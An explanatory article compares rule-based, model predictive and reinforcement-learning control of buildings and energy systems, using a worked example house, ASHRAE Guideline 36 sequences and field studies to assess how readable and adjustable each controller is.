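# Interpretability and reward flexibility in rule-based, model predictive and reinforcement-learning control of physical systems

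## What are the three kinds of controller, and what is being compared?

A controller is a device or program that adjusts a physical system to keep some quantity, such as the temperature of a room or the charge in a battery, where people want it. In rule-based control, engineers write the controller's rules by hand. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the system. In model-free reinforcement learning (RL), the controller learns from trial and reward, and doesn't use an explicit model to choose its actions.

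Much of the literature compares these approaches on energy and money saved. They also differ in whether an engineer can read and correct the controller, and in how easily people can state and later change its objectives. Both differences matter to whoever runs the plant for years afterwards. Most of the evidence on them comes from buildings and energy systems, especially heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), and may not apply to faster or more dangerous systems.

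### Feedback control

In feedback control, a sensor takes a measurement, the controller compares it with a target (the setpoint), an actuator such as a valve, pump or compressor carries out the resulting action, and the loop repeats. The loop is necessary because of disturbances, which are all the influences on the system other than the controller's actions. In a house, these include cold weather, sunshine, body heat and open windows. Unlike a timer that runs the boiler from six to nine every morning, a thermostat responds to disturbances, and it can do so without identifying them because they all affect the temperature it measures.

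Large installations arrange such loops in layers. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a rooftop unit whose coil valves hold the outgoing air at 55 °F (about 13 °C) all year. At a higher level, a schedule sets the rooms' heating target to 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7:00 to 22:00 and to 60 °F (about 16 °C) overnight. The valve loops are device-level control, and a supervisory controller sends them their targets.

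MPC and RL can work at either level. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested two advanced controllers in an occupied house in Indiana. Both sent the thermostat only a temperature setpoint, rounded to the nearest half degree, and the manufacturer's own control ran the heat pump. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) considered policies that work at a lower level, either setting the heat pump's water temperature between 25 and 45 °C, opening and closing the valve of each floor circuit, or doing both.

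An unreadable controller is less of a problem if it only issues setpoints, because technicians still understand the loops underneath and any limits built into those loops still work. A policy that moves the valves directly has fewer such loops beneath it.

Energy networks have a similar division of labour. *Towards Network-Aware Operation of Integrated Energy Systems* (Parisio, 2026) reviews coupled electricity, gas and heat networks at the layer where optimisation determines setpoints over minutes to hours. It leaves out the electrical grid's sub-second dynamics.

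### An example house

A small imaginary house gives the controllers something to control. Its indoor temperature follows

T(next) = T + (Δ/C) · [(Tout − T)/R + q]

where T is the indoor temperature now, Tout the outdoor temperature and Δ the length of the time step in hours. The heat capacity C is 5 kWh/°C, so warming the house by one degree takes 5 kWh. The thermal resistance R is 4 °C/kW, which means that every 4 degrees of difference between inside and outside drive 1 kW of heat out of the house. The heating adds q, anything from 0 to 10 kW, by way of a heat pump that delivers 3 units of heat per unit of electricity. Outdoors it is always 0 °C.

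To hold the house at 20 °C, the heat going in must equal the heat leaking out, so the square bracket has to be zero: (0 − 20)/4 + q = 0, which gives q = 5 kW. The heat pump draws 5/3, or about 1.67 kW of electricity, to supply it. With the heating off, a house at 20 °C cools by 1 °C in the first hour, and at full power it warms by 1 °C. (Hourly steps overstate the cooling slightly. The exact solution of the underlying differential equation gives 0.98 °C.)

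The temperature must stay between 20 and 21 °C. Electricity costs $0.10 per kWh, rising to $0.30 from 17:00 to 20:00. Each degree above 20 °C costs w dollars per hour. The weight w sets how much comfort counts against the electricity bill.

Real studies use models of this kind. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe the same model, with extra terms for sunshine and internal heat, as the simplest one of a heated zone that is useful for control. Parisio says first-order thermal models are typical for buildings in network studies. For the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues added a second resistance, between the air and the building's thermal mass, and let the heat pump's efficiency vary with the outdoor temperature. The imaginary house omits all these details, so it can show how a controller works but not how much one would save.

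### Rule-based control

A rule-based controller follows if-then rules, schedules and fixed feedback formulas written by engineers. The simplest is the on-off thermostat. In the example house, it might start the heat pump at full power when the temperature falls to 20.2 °C, stop it at 20.8 °C, and leave it on or off as it was in between. The gap between the thresholds, called the dead band, keeps the equipment from switching too often and wearing out. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report a similar ventilation rule in which the damper is 45% open at carbon dioxide levels up to 750 parts per million, 70% open up to 900, and fully open above that. A margin of 100 parts per million when the level is falling prevents rapid switching.

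Where on-off switching is too coarse, engineers use a formula that varies the action smoothly. The usual one is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

u = Kp · [e + (1/Ti) · ∫e dt + Td · de/dt]

Here u is the command to the actuator, e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, Kp is the gain, and Ti and Td are time constants. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Most HVAC systems react so slowly that field engineers normally leave out the last term.

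Neither the thermostat nor the PID formula accounts for future conditions. If the price triples at 17:00, the controller does nothing beforehand unless an engineer has written a rule for it. Even so, these methods dominate in practice. Manjavacas and colleagues describe commercial controllers based on deep RL (RL with neural networks) as "virtually non-existent" by comparison, and add that most installations of advanced building control use MPC.

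### Model predictive control

At every time step an MPC controller takes the current state of the system, searches for the sequence of future actions with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first action and discards the rest. At the next step it plans again from a fresh measurement. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set out the optimisation problem in a form that comes to this:

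minimise V(x(N)) + Σ ℓ(x(k), u(k)), summed over k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

by choosing the actions u(0), …, u(N − 1), subject to

x(0) = s

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

h(x(k), u(k)) ≥ 0

Here s is the current state of the system, x(k) is the predicted state k steps ahead, u(k) is the action planned for that step, and N is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. The model f predicts the next state from a state and an action, taking into account forecasts of the weather or other disturbances. The cost function ℓ assigns a cost to each step, and V assigns one to the final state, though designers often set V to zero. The last line gives the hard constraints, which every plan must satisfy. Penalties are part of the cost, so the best plan may incur one if that reduces other costs by more.

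For the example house with hourly steps, x is the temperature, u is the heat q, and f is the house equation. The cost of hour k is

p(k) · q(k)/3 + w · (T(k+1) − 20)

with p(k) the electricity price in that hour. The hard constraints are 20 ≤ T ≤ 21 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 10. A 24-hour horizon leaves the optimiser 24 values of q to choose, and it chooses them afresh every hour.

The weights are explicit. *Data-driven Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Building Energy Management* (Zhang, Seal and colleagues, 2021) gives a common textbook version, in which one weight multiplies the squared distance from a target, such as a reference temperature, and another multiplies the squared change in the action from one step to the next. Raising the second weight makes the equipment run more smoothly but follow the target less closely. In Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues expressed everything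 in dollars: $0.15 per kWh of energy, $0.80 per kW of the highest demand in the day's plan, and a price for each degree-hour away from the temperature the occupants had chosen.

### Model-free reinforcement learning

Model-free RL produces a policy, a mapping from what the controller observes to what it does. In deep RL the policy is a neural network. During training the policy issues an action, the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the network's parameters towards actions that led to more reward. The aim is to maximise the expected value of the return:

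G(t) = r(t+1) + γ · r(t+2) + γ² · r(t+3) + … = Σ γ^k · r(t+k+1), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

G(t) is the return from time t, and r(t+1) is the reward that follows the action taken at time t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a dollar saved 24 hours later counts as about 79 cents. "Expected" means averaged over the weather and everything else that varies by chance.

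The reward in the example house could be the negative of the hourly MPC cost, with a penalty for leaving the 20 to 21 °C band. Both controllers would then optimise nearly the same objective, and Reiter and colleagues treat MPC and RL as two ways of solving the same problem. They differ in when they optimise. MPC optimises during operation for the current situation, while RL optimises beforehand across the situations that came up in training and stores the result in the network's parameters. The program that then runs in the house turns an observation into an action in one quick calculation. The weight w normally doesn't appear in that program, because it was used only during training to shape the parameters. This explains much of the difference in readability and flexibility between the two controllers.

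A "model-free" reinforcement-learning policy doesn't use a model when it picks an action, but engineers usually train it in a simulator, which is itself a model. Training on a real building would take too long and need too much data. The simulated training often covers what Manjavacas and colleagues put at several years of operation.

### Where model-based reinforcement learning sits

Model-based RL first learns a model of how the system responds, then uses it to plan or train. This makes it very close to MPC, and Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary "blurry". In their own trial, for example, both controllers in the Indiana house used the same resistance-capacitance model of the building, planned 24 hours ahead in hourly steps, solved an optimisation problem each time and applied the first action. Engineers fitted the MPC model beforehand and left it fixed. The RL controller learned its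 model and its internal cost parameters by imitating historical operating data, and continued to adjust them every midnight.

Even that distinction is not firm, because adaptive MPC also updates its model during operation. Reiter and colleagues, who mostly use "RL" to mean model-free RL, note that researchers often class MPC with online model learning as model-based RL.

A controller's name is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can understand how it works. An engineer could inspect the "RL" controller in Indiana and find a thermal resistance with a physical meaning. Another model-based RL controller might use a deep neural network as its model, and Mulayim and colleagues point out that such models lack physical interpretability. It is more informative to ask whether the controller uses an explicit model and an explicit objective to choose each action, and whether a person can understand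 them.

### Four tests of interpretability

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) acknowledge in their joint technical specification, TS 6254, that the field uses "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. They adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term without separating the two. They wrote the document for machine learning and AI systems, but several of its definitions fit a thermostat or an optimiser just as well. For someone responsible for a plant, interpretability consists of four practical abilities.

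A control law is readable if an engineer can find, in the controller itself, what determines its actions. This is close to what ISO/IEC call intrinsic interpretability, where a model holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. According to the ISO/IEC specification, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even when every parameter is open to inspection.

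**Predicting its response.** Can the engineer tell in advance what the controller will do on a day colder than any so far? ISO/IEC define a strict version, simulatability, in which a person works out the output mentally. That is too strict for MPC, which uses a solver to compute its output. Letting the engineer run the software would be too lenient, since anyone can feed one input to a neural network and note the output. A reasonable middle standard is that the engineer can predict from the controller's parts which way its response will move across a range of conditions and roughly where it will stop.

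**Tracing a fault to a part.** The example house is at 19 °C at seven in the morning. The cause might be a bad sensor, a wrong value of R, a poor weather forecast or a weight set too low. ISO/IEC lists finding the causes of an incorrect decision as one purpose of explainability. For a controller, the cause has to be a component that a technician can check separately.

**Correcting one behaviour without disturbing others.** The specification covers this less fully. It mentions that explanations can help developers find and fix bugs, but a plant operator also needs a fix that leaves other behaviour unchanged. Even readable controllers don't always allow this. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe heating circuits on a shared supply, where moving one valve changes the pressure at the others, so the loops may keep reacting to one another. Adjusting one loop can therefore upset the rest,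 even though each loop is simple.

A controller can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, an MPC controller that uses a neural network as its model has an objective and limits that people can read, but how the network makes its predictions may be impossible to follow.

Having an explanation of a controller is different from having any of the four abilities. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a second method produces after an opaque controller has acted. Suppose a learned policy in the example house starts heating hard at 16:00, and a separate program fitted to the policy's logged actions attributes this to the price rise at 17:00. The price rose at 17:00 on every logged day, so the explanation fits the log even if the policy responds only to the clock. In that case, if the utility moves the peak to 18:00, the policy will still start heating at 16:00, and anyone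 relying on the explanation will wrongly expect it to start later.

The ISO/IEC definitions allow for this. An explanation can express a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to reach the decision whether or not the system used it. A post-hoc explanation may be either, and the engineer reading it often cannot easily tell which.

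### Two parts of reward flexibility

Reward flexibility covers which objectives a controller can take on at all, and how cheaply people can change them after commissioning.

Some objectives are easy to write as a formula, such as energy cost, peak demand, load shifting and keeping temperature and humidity within a range, all of which Zhang and colleagues list. Others, such as an occupant's sense that the heating is fussy, have no obvious formula. It also matters whether an objective is a hard constraint or a penalty, because the controller can sacrifice it for cheaper electricity only if it is a penalty. Most rule-based controllers have neither a reward nor a cost function. The engineer chooses thresholds and schedules with an objective in mind, but the objective itself is not written into the rules, so there is no single number to change if someone asks the controller to "care a fifth less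 about comfort".

A heating controller may need to change because of a new tariff, a tenant who likes 21 °C, or a battery in the garage. The work may involve editing one number, re-tuning several, or collecting data and training again, and in each case somebody should test the result before it runs the heating. In a survey, Reiter and colleagues judge that MPC with a physical model can adapt to new requirements, whereas RL may need a whole new set of training data when the cost function changes. This is a general assessment, not a measurement of hours or dollars.

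The same survey also gives a reason to score the two parts separately. MPC solvers that rely on derivatives need smooth formulas for the objective and the model. Model-free RL needs only a number after each action, however that number is calculated, so it can accept objectives that these solvers cannot handle. It can still take more work to change than an MPC controller.

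## What can engineers read and change in a rule-based controller?

An engineer can usually read and edit a single rule in a rule-based controller without much trouble. It is harder to predict what many rules will do together, or to tell from a rule what its author was trying to achieve.

### Thermostats, PID loops and schedules

At full power, the heat pump warms the example house through the thermostat's dead band, from 20.2 to 20.8 °C, in about 37 minutes. With the heat pump off, the house cools back in about 35. An engineer who finds this swing too wide can narrow the dead band to 0.2 °C, and can calculate beforehand that the heat pump will then start every 24 minutes instead of every 72. Real systems are harder to predict because, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note, hot water left in the radiators keeps warming a room after the heating stops.

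The behaviour of a PID loop is harder to work out. Suppose a proportional rule supplies 10 kW of heat for every degree the house is below 20 °C. If the house loses about 5 kW, it settles roughly half a degree too cold, because the rule supplies 5 kW only when the error is that large. The integral term closes the gap by adding heat as the error accumulates. An engineer can read the gain and the time constant in the controller's settings, but whether the temperature holds steady or oscillates also depends on the building, which the formula doesn't describe. If the building or its equipment changes, the loop may need retuning.

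Schedules are simpler still, though they can disrupt a PID loop. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heating plant that shuts down from 22:00 to 06:00 while its control loop stays active. All night the integral term accumulates an error that the heating cannot correct, a fault called integral windup. When the plant restarts, the valve stays fully open and the room overshoots its target by more than 6 °C. Switching the loop off with the plant keeps the overshoot below half a degree. The schedule and the loop each work properly alone, so someone checking them one at a time would miss the fault.

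### Guideline 36 and trim-and-respond

A large building may have hundreds of these loops, plus rules that coordinate them. According to Zhou's *The State of ASHRAE Guideline 36*, contractors have often copied that logic from earlier projects or manufacturers' templates. ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers, published Guideline 36 in 2018 to replace this mix of copied logic with standard written control sequences.

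Many of these sequences use trim-and-respond logic. Consider a central fan that pushes air through ducts to many zones, each with a damper that opens when the zone needs more air. The fan should maintain just enough pressure for the neediest zones. A zone sends a request when its damper is more than 95% open, and up to three requests if it is also getting far less air than it should. The controller counts the requests, R, and disregards the first few, I. In a worked example by ASHRAE (2019), I is 2 and the controller applies this rule every two minutes:

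- If R ≤ I, lower the pressure setpoint by 10 pascals (Pa).
- If R > I, raise it by 15 × (R − I) Pa, but by no more than 37 Pa.

The setpoint starts at 120 Pa. The last column gives the result under an earlier version of the rule, which ASHRAE replaced in 2019.

| Time | Requests | Change (Pa) | Setpoint (Pa) | Setpoint under the old rule (Pa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:02 | 1 | −10 | 110 | 110 |
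| 12:04 | 2 | −10 | 100 | 100 |
| 12:06 | 3 | +15 | 115 | 105 |
| 12:08 | 4 | +30 | 145 | 125 |
| 12:10 | 6 | +37 | 182 | 152 |
| 12:12 | 3 | +15 | 197 | 157 |
| 12:14 | 0 | −10 | 187 | 147 |

Anyone can reproduce this by hand. The number of ignored requests is the closest thing in the rule to a weight, although it doesn't express how much energy a given amount of responsiveness is worth. In Addendum s to the guideline, ASHRAE (2024) explains that a low value makes the system more responsive and a high value saves more energy. The original default was 2 for most uses, regardless of building size, and ASHRAE found that projects seldom changed it. The new default is 10% of the zones or systems that can send requests, which would be 15 in a building with 146 zones.

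### Applying the four tests

Engineers can read a written control sequence more easily than the logic installed in a controller. Zhou reports that manufacturers put their control logic in proprietary software, which the mechanical engineers who specify a system often cannot open or cannot interpret without the manufacturer's training.

A controller's behavior is difficult to predict when its rules feed into one another. In Addendum h, ASHRAE (2024) describes such a problem in a published edition of Guideline 36, which was written by specialists. While a building warms up in the morning, one rule sets the target for the central supply air at 95 °F (35 °C), and another passes that target on to every zone's heating unit. In a zone that is already warm enough, the hot-water valve is closed, so the air leaving the unit is far below 95 °F. This large gap triggers a third rule, meant to detect unmet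 demand, which sends three requests for hotter water even though the zone doesn't need heat. ASHRAE fixed this by requiring the valve to be more than 95% open before a unit can send a request.

A single faulty zone can also disrupt trim-and-respond. A zone with a leaking valve or an unreasonably low temperature setting, which engineers call a rogue zone, may send requests all day and drive the setpoint for the whole system to its limit. *Safe Enough for the Cath Lab*, by Casillas, House and colleagues, describes a hospital in Glendale, California, where engineers added three rules to detect rogue zones and ignore their requests. One rule applies when a zone's temperature setting has been at or below 67 °F (about 19 °C) for an hour. These rules make sense, but they also give the next engineer more to keep track of.

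Engineers can readily trace faults in a rule-based controller, provided that somebody records the data. Casillas and colleagues explained a whole day of changes in the hospital's air-temperature setpoint by counting requests. Between 2 and 3 in the morning, for example, high humidity in the cardiac laboratories generated enough requests to lower the setpoint from about 58 °F to just under 55 °F. Without records, a fault can stay hidden for a long time. ACHR News, a trade publication, describes a museum where a badly tuned loop kept opening first the heating valve and then the cooling valve too far. The galleries stayed comfortable, so everyone assumed the system worked until a graph of the air temperature made the fault obvious.

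Corrections can also be quick. Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues report in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software* that a heating valve swung between fully open and fully closed for several hours. Software opened the valve in two steps, measured how the air temperature responded and calculated new PID settings. By the next day, the valve had stopped swinging.

But a correction may change more than the engineer intended, as ASHRAE's 2019 revision of trim-and-respond illustrates. The old rule trimmed the setpoint at every step and added any response on top. If the two amounts were equal and there was exactly one excess request, they cancelled and the setpoint stuck. The new rule either trims or responds, which prevents the cancellation but also makes every response stronger. The same requests that used to leave the setpoint at 147 Pa now leave it at 187 Pa. The gap would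 probably be smaller in a real building, since higher pressure satisfies the zones sooner and the requests stop. Even so, an engineer who adopts the revision to stop the setpoint from sticking should check its effect on fan energy.

### How often are installed rules wrong?

Operational problems are very common in commercial HVAC systems, though the data don't show how many are caused by bad rules. Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, collected reports from fault-detection software covering 3,660 air-handling units, the central units that condition and distribute air. On an average day, 40% of them had at least one reported fault. The most common fault, a supply-air temperature that didn't match its setpoint, was reported at least once on 55% of the units. A bad control sequence could cause this mismatch, but so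 could a problem in the chilled-water supply. The overall count also includes failed sensors and stuck valves, as well as some false alarms from the software.

Projects in which engineers rewrote the rules provide stronger evidence about the rules themselves. *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, by Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues, compiled 17 projects that installed parts of Guideline 36 by reprogramming alone. Energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation fell by a median of 18%, with a range from 2% to 49%. Most of the projects were in California, and owners who take on such work may have had unusually poor controls. Still, the savings suggest that many installed rules are much worse than the best available ones. When a trial compares MPC or RL with neglected rules, part of the improvement it measures may therefore be achievable by updating the rules.

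Problems that are found don't always get fixed. Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities*, examined data from 151 US buildings and found room for improvement in almost every one, but at least one finding was acted on in only 69 of them.

New rules can also be implemented badly. Zhou describes a small library in Minnesota whose owner hired a contractor to install Guideline 36 without a mechanical engineer. The contractor programmed most of the sequences but never enabled or properly tuned several important ones, including those for warming the building up and for letting it cool when empty. The heating units in the rooms were also too weak, so operators had to keep the central air as hot as 90 °F (32 °C) in winter, contrary to the guideline's intent. Weather-adjusted electricity use rose by 2.8%. At a second,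 larger building, the consultant judged the guideline too complex and specified a simpler sequence. Zhou cautions that the two buildings illustrate these difficulties but don't show how common they are.

The evidence on overrides is patchier. In *Operator Error*, Calabrese (2014) draws on a contractor's experience and reports often finding systems partly overridden, with equipment switched off or forced on regardless of the design. Granderson and colleagues describe software that checked 250 zone units against one site's temperature policy and found 30 cases outside it. In another of their tests, a fully open chilled-water valve was not cooling the air enough, and an override then partly closed it, which worsened the problem until the next morning. Overrides may be less of a worry in homes. In ASHRAE Journal's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021), researcher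 Brent Huchuk reports that overrides affected heating and cooling run times less than people tend to assume, and that only a small group of users left their thermostats permanently overridden.

### A preheating rule in the example house

The price of electricity in the example house triples at 17:00, so an engineer might add a rule that raises the thermostat's target by 0.8 °C shortly before. But raising both thresholds of the existing thermostat by 0.8 °C moves the upper one from 20.8 to 21.6 °C, above the 21 °C limit. The engineer also has to narrow the dead band to between 20.0 and 20.2 °C and accept more frequent switching.

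The new rule raises both thresholds by 0.8 °C from 16:10 to 17:00. If we ignore the small swing within the dead band, the house warms from 20 to 20.8 °C by 17:00 and cools back to 20 °C with the heating off. This stores 4 kWh of heat, which takes 1.33 kWh of electricity. Buying that electricity at $0.10 per kWh instead of $0.30 saves about 27 cents a day, if we also ignore a little extra heat leakage.

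Whether 0.8 °C is the right amount depends on the comfort weight w, the cost of one degree above 20 °C for one hour. A larger preheat makes the house warmer and also keeps it warm for longer, so the discomfort grows with the square of the preheat. For a preheat of x degrees and a price gap of g dollars per kWh, the net benefit is roughly

(5/3) · g · x − w · x²

which is greatest at x = 5g/(6w). With g = $0.20, a preheat of 0.8 °C is best if w is about $0.21.

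If the utility cuts the peak price to $0.20, the price gap halves, and so does the best preheat, to 0.4 °C. The old rule still adds 0.8 °C, which saves about 13 cents but causes about 13 cents' worth of discomfort, so it has no net benefit. No alarm goes off, because the rule is working as written. An engineer who opens the controller will find two times and the number 0.8, but not the price gap or comfort weight used to choose them. To correct the rule, the engineer has to lower the preheat to 0.4 °C and also move the start to about 16:35. Otherwise the house reaches 20.4 °C 25 minutes earlier than necessary.

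### The case for and against rules

The best argument for rules is that engineers can check them with little effort. Granderson and colleagues describe an automated test that changes a zone's temperature settings so that the zone should need no heating or cooling, then heating, then cooling, for about half an hour each. The engineer knows in advance what positions the valve and damper should take in each state, so the software can mark each result as a pass or a fail. Zhou reports that a committee is developing a standard test of whether manufacturers' software follows Guideline 36 correctly. Because rules are predictable, they are also a natural fallback when a more complicated controller fails. Some researchers use algorithms to turn learned policies into decision trees that people can read like rules.

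Most operators understand a thermostat or a schedule, but that familiarity does not always extend to more complex rule-based controllers. The operators in Minnesota told interviewers that they lacked the training to troubleshoot Guideline 36 without accidentally disabling its energy-saving features.

The main objection to rules is that they have no explicit trade-off to adjust, so each new objective needs its own logic. Addendum z (ASHRAE, 2024) adds a limit on supply-air temperature because buildings that follow Guideline 36 can have trouble with high humidity. The engineers at the Glendale hospital wanted humidity in three cardiac laboratories to take priority over energy savings. They had no weight to raise, so they made each laboratory send nine requests when it became too humid. The system starts lowering the air temperature at nine requests, so one humid laboratory is always enough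 to trigger it. This works, but the number nine makes sense only to someone who knows the threshold.

Rules also make little use of forecasts. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *BuildingGym* that rule-based control is too inflexible for changing weather and signals from the power grid. This criticism fits fixed schedules better than trim-and-respond, which adapts to demand every few minutes, though only after that demand has appeared. In the example house, 50 minutes at full power would add only about 0.4 °C if it were −10 °C outside, so the preheating rule would fall short. An engineer could add a rule that starts heating earlier on cold days. Guideline 36 already has a similar rule, which calculates how early each zone must start warming up before people arrive. The committee had to revise the earlier logic, which began warming a whole group of zones as soon as any one of them reached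 its start time (ASHRAE, 2024, Addendum e).

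## What can engineers read and change in model predictive control?

Unlike the preheating rule, an MPC controller for the example house contains the electricity prices, the comfort weight, the temperature limits and a model of the house, and calculates from them how much to preheat. An engineer can read and change each of these separately, but predicting their combined effect is often harder.

### One cycle of the controller

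*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete example, in which an MPC controller runs the heat pump of a simulated house in Brussels with 192 m² of floor area and underfloor heating. The controller repeats the same cycle every 15 minutes.

The cycle starts with an estimate of the state. The model tracks the temperatures of the room, the building's heavy interior parts, the walls, the floor, and the condenser, where the heat pump gives off its heat. The controller measures only the room temperature and, while the heat pump is running, the heat it delivers. A standard method called a Kalman filter estimates the other temperatures. It predicts the sensor readings, compares them with the actual ones, and adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference.

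The controller also uses forecasts for the next 24 hours, which cover the outdoor temperature, sunshine, heat from the family of five and their appliances, and the comfort limits, which are tighter when the family is at home. The forecasts in this simulation were exact, but a real controller's forecasts can be wrong.

A solver then searches for the cheapest plan, choosing the compressor's output and whether the heat pump is on at each of 96 steps. The search takes about four seconds on average. The controller carries out only the first step before the cycle starts again.

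Reiter and colleagues note that MPC can perform remarkably well even when its model is inaccurate and the controller doesn't account for the inaccuracy. Constant replanning helps, but it can also hide a fault, so a house may stay comfortable for months while its controller relies on a wrong model.

### How much should the example house preheat?

The control problem for the example house is simple enough to solve by hand. We treat time as continuous and assume the temperature rises by 1 °C per hour at full power and falls by 1 °C per hour with the heating off. The controller preheats the house to d degrees above 20 °C by 17:00, when the electricity price rises from $0.10 to $0.30 per kWh. It then leaves the heating off until the house returns to 20 °C.

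As with the preheating rule, the house buys 5d/3 kWh of electricity at 20 cents less per kWh, which saves 0.333d dollars.

A warmer house also leaks more heat, which the earlier calculation ignored. The house is above 20 °C for 2d hours, by d/2 degrees on average, which makes d² degree-hours. Each degree-hour leaks an extra quarter of a kWh of heat, and replacing it takes 1/12 kWh of electricity. Half of this loss occurs before 17:00 and half after, so the average price is $0.20 and the leak costs about 0.017d² dollars. Discomfort costs another wd². The net benefit in dollars per day is

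0.333d − 0.017d² − wd²

which is greatest at

d = 0.333 / (2(w + 0.017))

If w is $0.20 per degree-hour, the best preheat is about 0.8 °C, so heating starts at about 16:14. The household gains 13 cents a day after allowing for discomfort. If w is $0.10, the formula gives 1.4 °C, but the hard constraint at 21 °C limits this to 1 °C.

An engineer can use the formula to predict how the controller will respond to a change in w. Doubling w from $0.20 to $0.40 roughly halves the preheat. Reducing w increases the preheat until the plan hits the limit at w = $0.15, and reducing it further has no effect.

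### What a shadow price tells an engineer

With w at $0.10 and the house limited to 21 °C, slightly more preheating would still lower the cost. The net benefit changes by 0.333 − 2(w + 0.017)d dollars per extra degree. At d = 1 this is 0.333 − 0.233, or $0.10 per degree. This is the limit's shadow price, the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. Raising the limit by a tenth of a degree would save about a cent a day.

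Solvers commonly produce shadow prices, also called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) multipliers, as a by-product. A positive shadow price means the limit is active, so the plan would be different without it. When w is $0.20, the plan peaks at 20.8 °C, below the 21 °C limit, so the limit's shadow price is zero.

Suppose the occupants complain that the house is too warm at five o'clock, and the engineer finds a shadow price of $0.10 on the upper temperature limit. More heat would lower the cost function further, and only the limit prevents it. Raising w from $0.10 to $0.14 would therefore change nothing, so the engineer has to lower the limit or raise w above $0.15.

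A shadow price is only accurate for small changes to the limit. Removing the limit would save about 2 cents a day, half the saving calculated from $0.10 per degree, because each further degree saves less than the one before. The shadow price also leaves out anything that isn't in the cost function, such as the cost of replacing a wooden floor that the limit is there to protect.

### Tracing a fault

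Suppose w should be $0.20, so the house should reach 20.8 °C at 17:00, but it only reaches 20.4 °C. Any of the four faults below could be the cause. An engineer can tell the faults apart if the controller stores its plans.

| Fault | Planned temperature at 17:00 | Measured temperature | Other evidence in the stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak price entered as $0.20 | 20.4 °C | 20.4 °C | The price differs from the utility's tariff |
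| Heat capacity in the model is half the true value | 20.8 °C | 20.4 °C | Heating starts at 16:37 instead of 16:14 |
| Comfort weight entered as $0.40 | 20.4 °C | 20.4 °C | The upper limit is not active |
| Upper limit entered as 20.4 °C | 20.4 °C | 20.4 °C | The limit is active, with a shadow price of $0.16 per degree |

Only the wrong heat capacity makes the prediction differ from the measurement. The model predicts that the house will warm twice as fast as it does, so the controller starts heating too late. In the other three cases, the house behaves as the plan predicted, and the mistake is in the instructions someone gave the controller.

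A sensor error is harder to detect. If the thermometer reads 0.4 °C too high, the plan and the measurement both show 20.8 °C, and the engineer needs a second thermometer to detect it.

Blum, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control*, traced faults in a California office building by storing every forecast, which let them rerun the optimisation for any past moment with the data it had used at the time. They found this very helpful for debugging and tuning. When an alarm shut off the compressors in one rooftop unit, they set the upper limit on that unit's compressor signal to zero. The optimiser then planned without those compressors until they were working again and the team restored the limit.

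Engineers could also learn about the equipment from the model. The team's software re-estimated the model's parameters from recent data every day, and during early trials the parameters relating fan power to airflow shifted after someone replaced the air filters. Some faults came from the measurements. The outdoor sensors on the rooftop units had read up to 4 °C too low at night and about 5 °C too high by day, probably because they exchanged heat with nearby surfaces.

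This evidence comes from one building, run by the researchers who designed the controller. It shows that such tracing is possible, but not that a typical maintenance team could do it.

Because the parts are separate, people can also change the controller's inputs without changing the optimiser. *InstructMPC* (2025) uses a large language model to turn human instructions into forecasts. If someone announced a public event on a university campus, for example, the controller would plan for the extra demand with the same cost function and limits.

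### Weights without clear units

In the example house, w is a price in dollars per degree-hour, so an owner can compare it with the electricity bill. Many weights have no such meaning. For example, the textbook cost function from Zhang and colleagues weights squared temperature errors, and few building owners could put a dollar value on a squared degree.

Liebeskind and colleagues divide energy use by a reference value before adding the weighted comfort violation. For their house, a weight of 1 makes one degree-hour outside the comfort limits count as much as 4 kWh of electricity. An engineer can calculate this equivalence but can't read it directly from the weight in the settings file.

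The effect of this weight was also very uneven. Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve values from 0.02 to 2. At 0.07 and below, the MPC controller left the heating off because a cold house had the lowest total cost, but at 0.11 it heated the house. Between 0.375 and 2, energy use rose by only 3%. Halving the weight from 2 would therefore change energy use very little, but halving it from 0.11 would turn the heating off.

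### Penalties that look like limits

A hard constraint can leave the solver with no solution. If an open window has cooled the example house to 18 °C, no plan can bring it back to 20 °C within an hour. Reiter and colleagues explain that practical controllers therefore often penalise violations instead of forbidding them. Blum and colleagues penalised violations of both room and supply-air temperature limits.

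If the penalty exceeds the shadow price, the controller behaves exactly as if the limit were hard whenever the limit can be met. In the example house with w at $0.10, any penalty above $0.10 per degree of overshoot keeps the peak at 21 °C, while a penalty of $0.05 lets it rise to 21.2 °C.

But shadow prices change with the tariff. A penalty of $0.20 is enough today, but if the peak price of electricity rose to $0.50, the best plan would take the house to 21.9 °C, even though the settings would still list 21 °C as the maximum. To know whether the limit will hold, an engineer has to compare the penalty with the highest likely shadow price.

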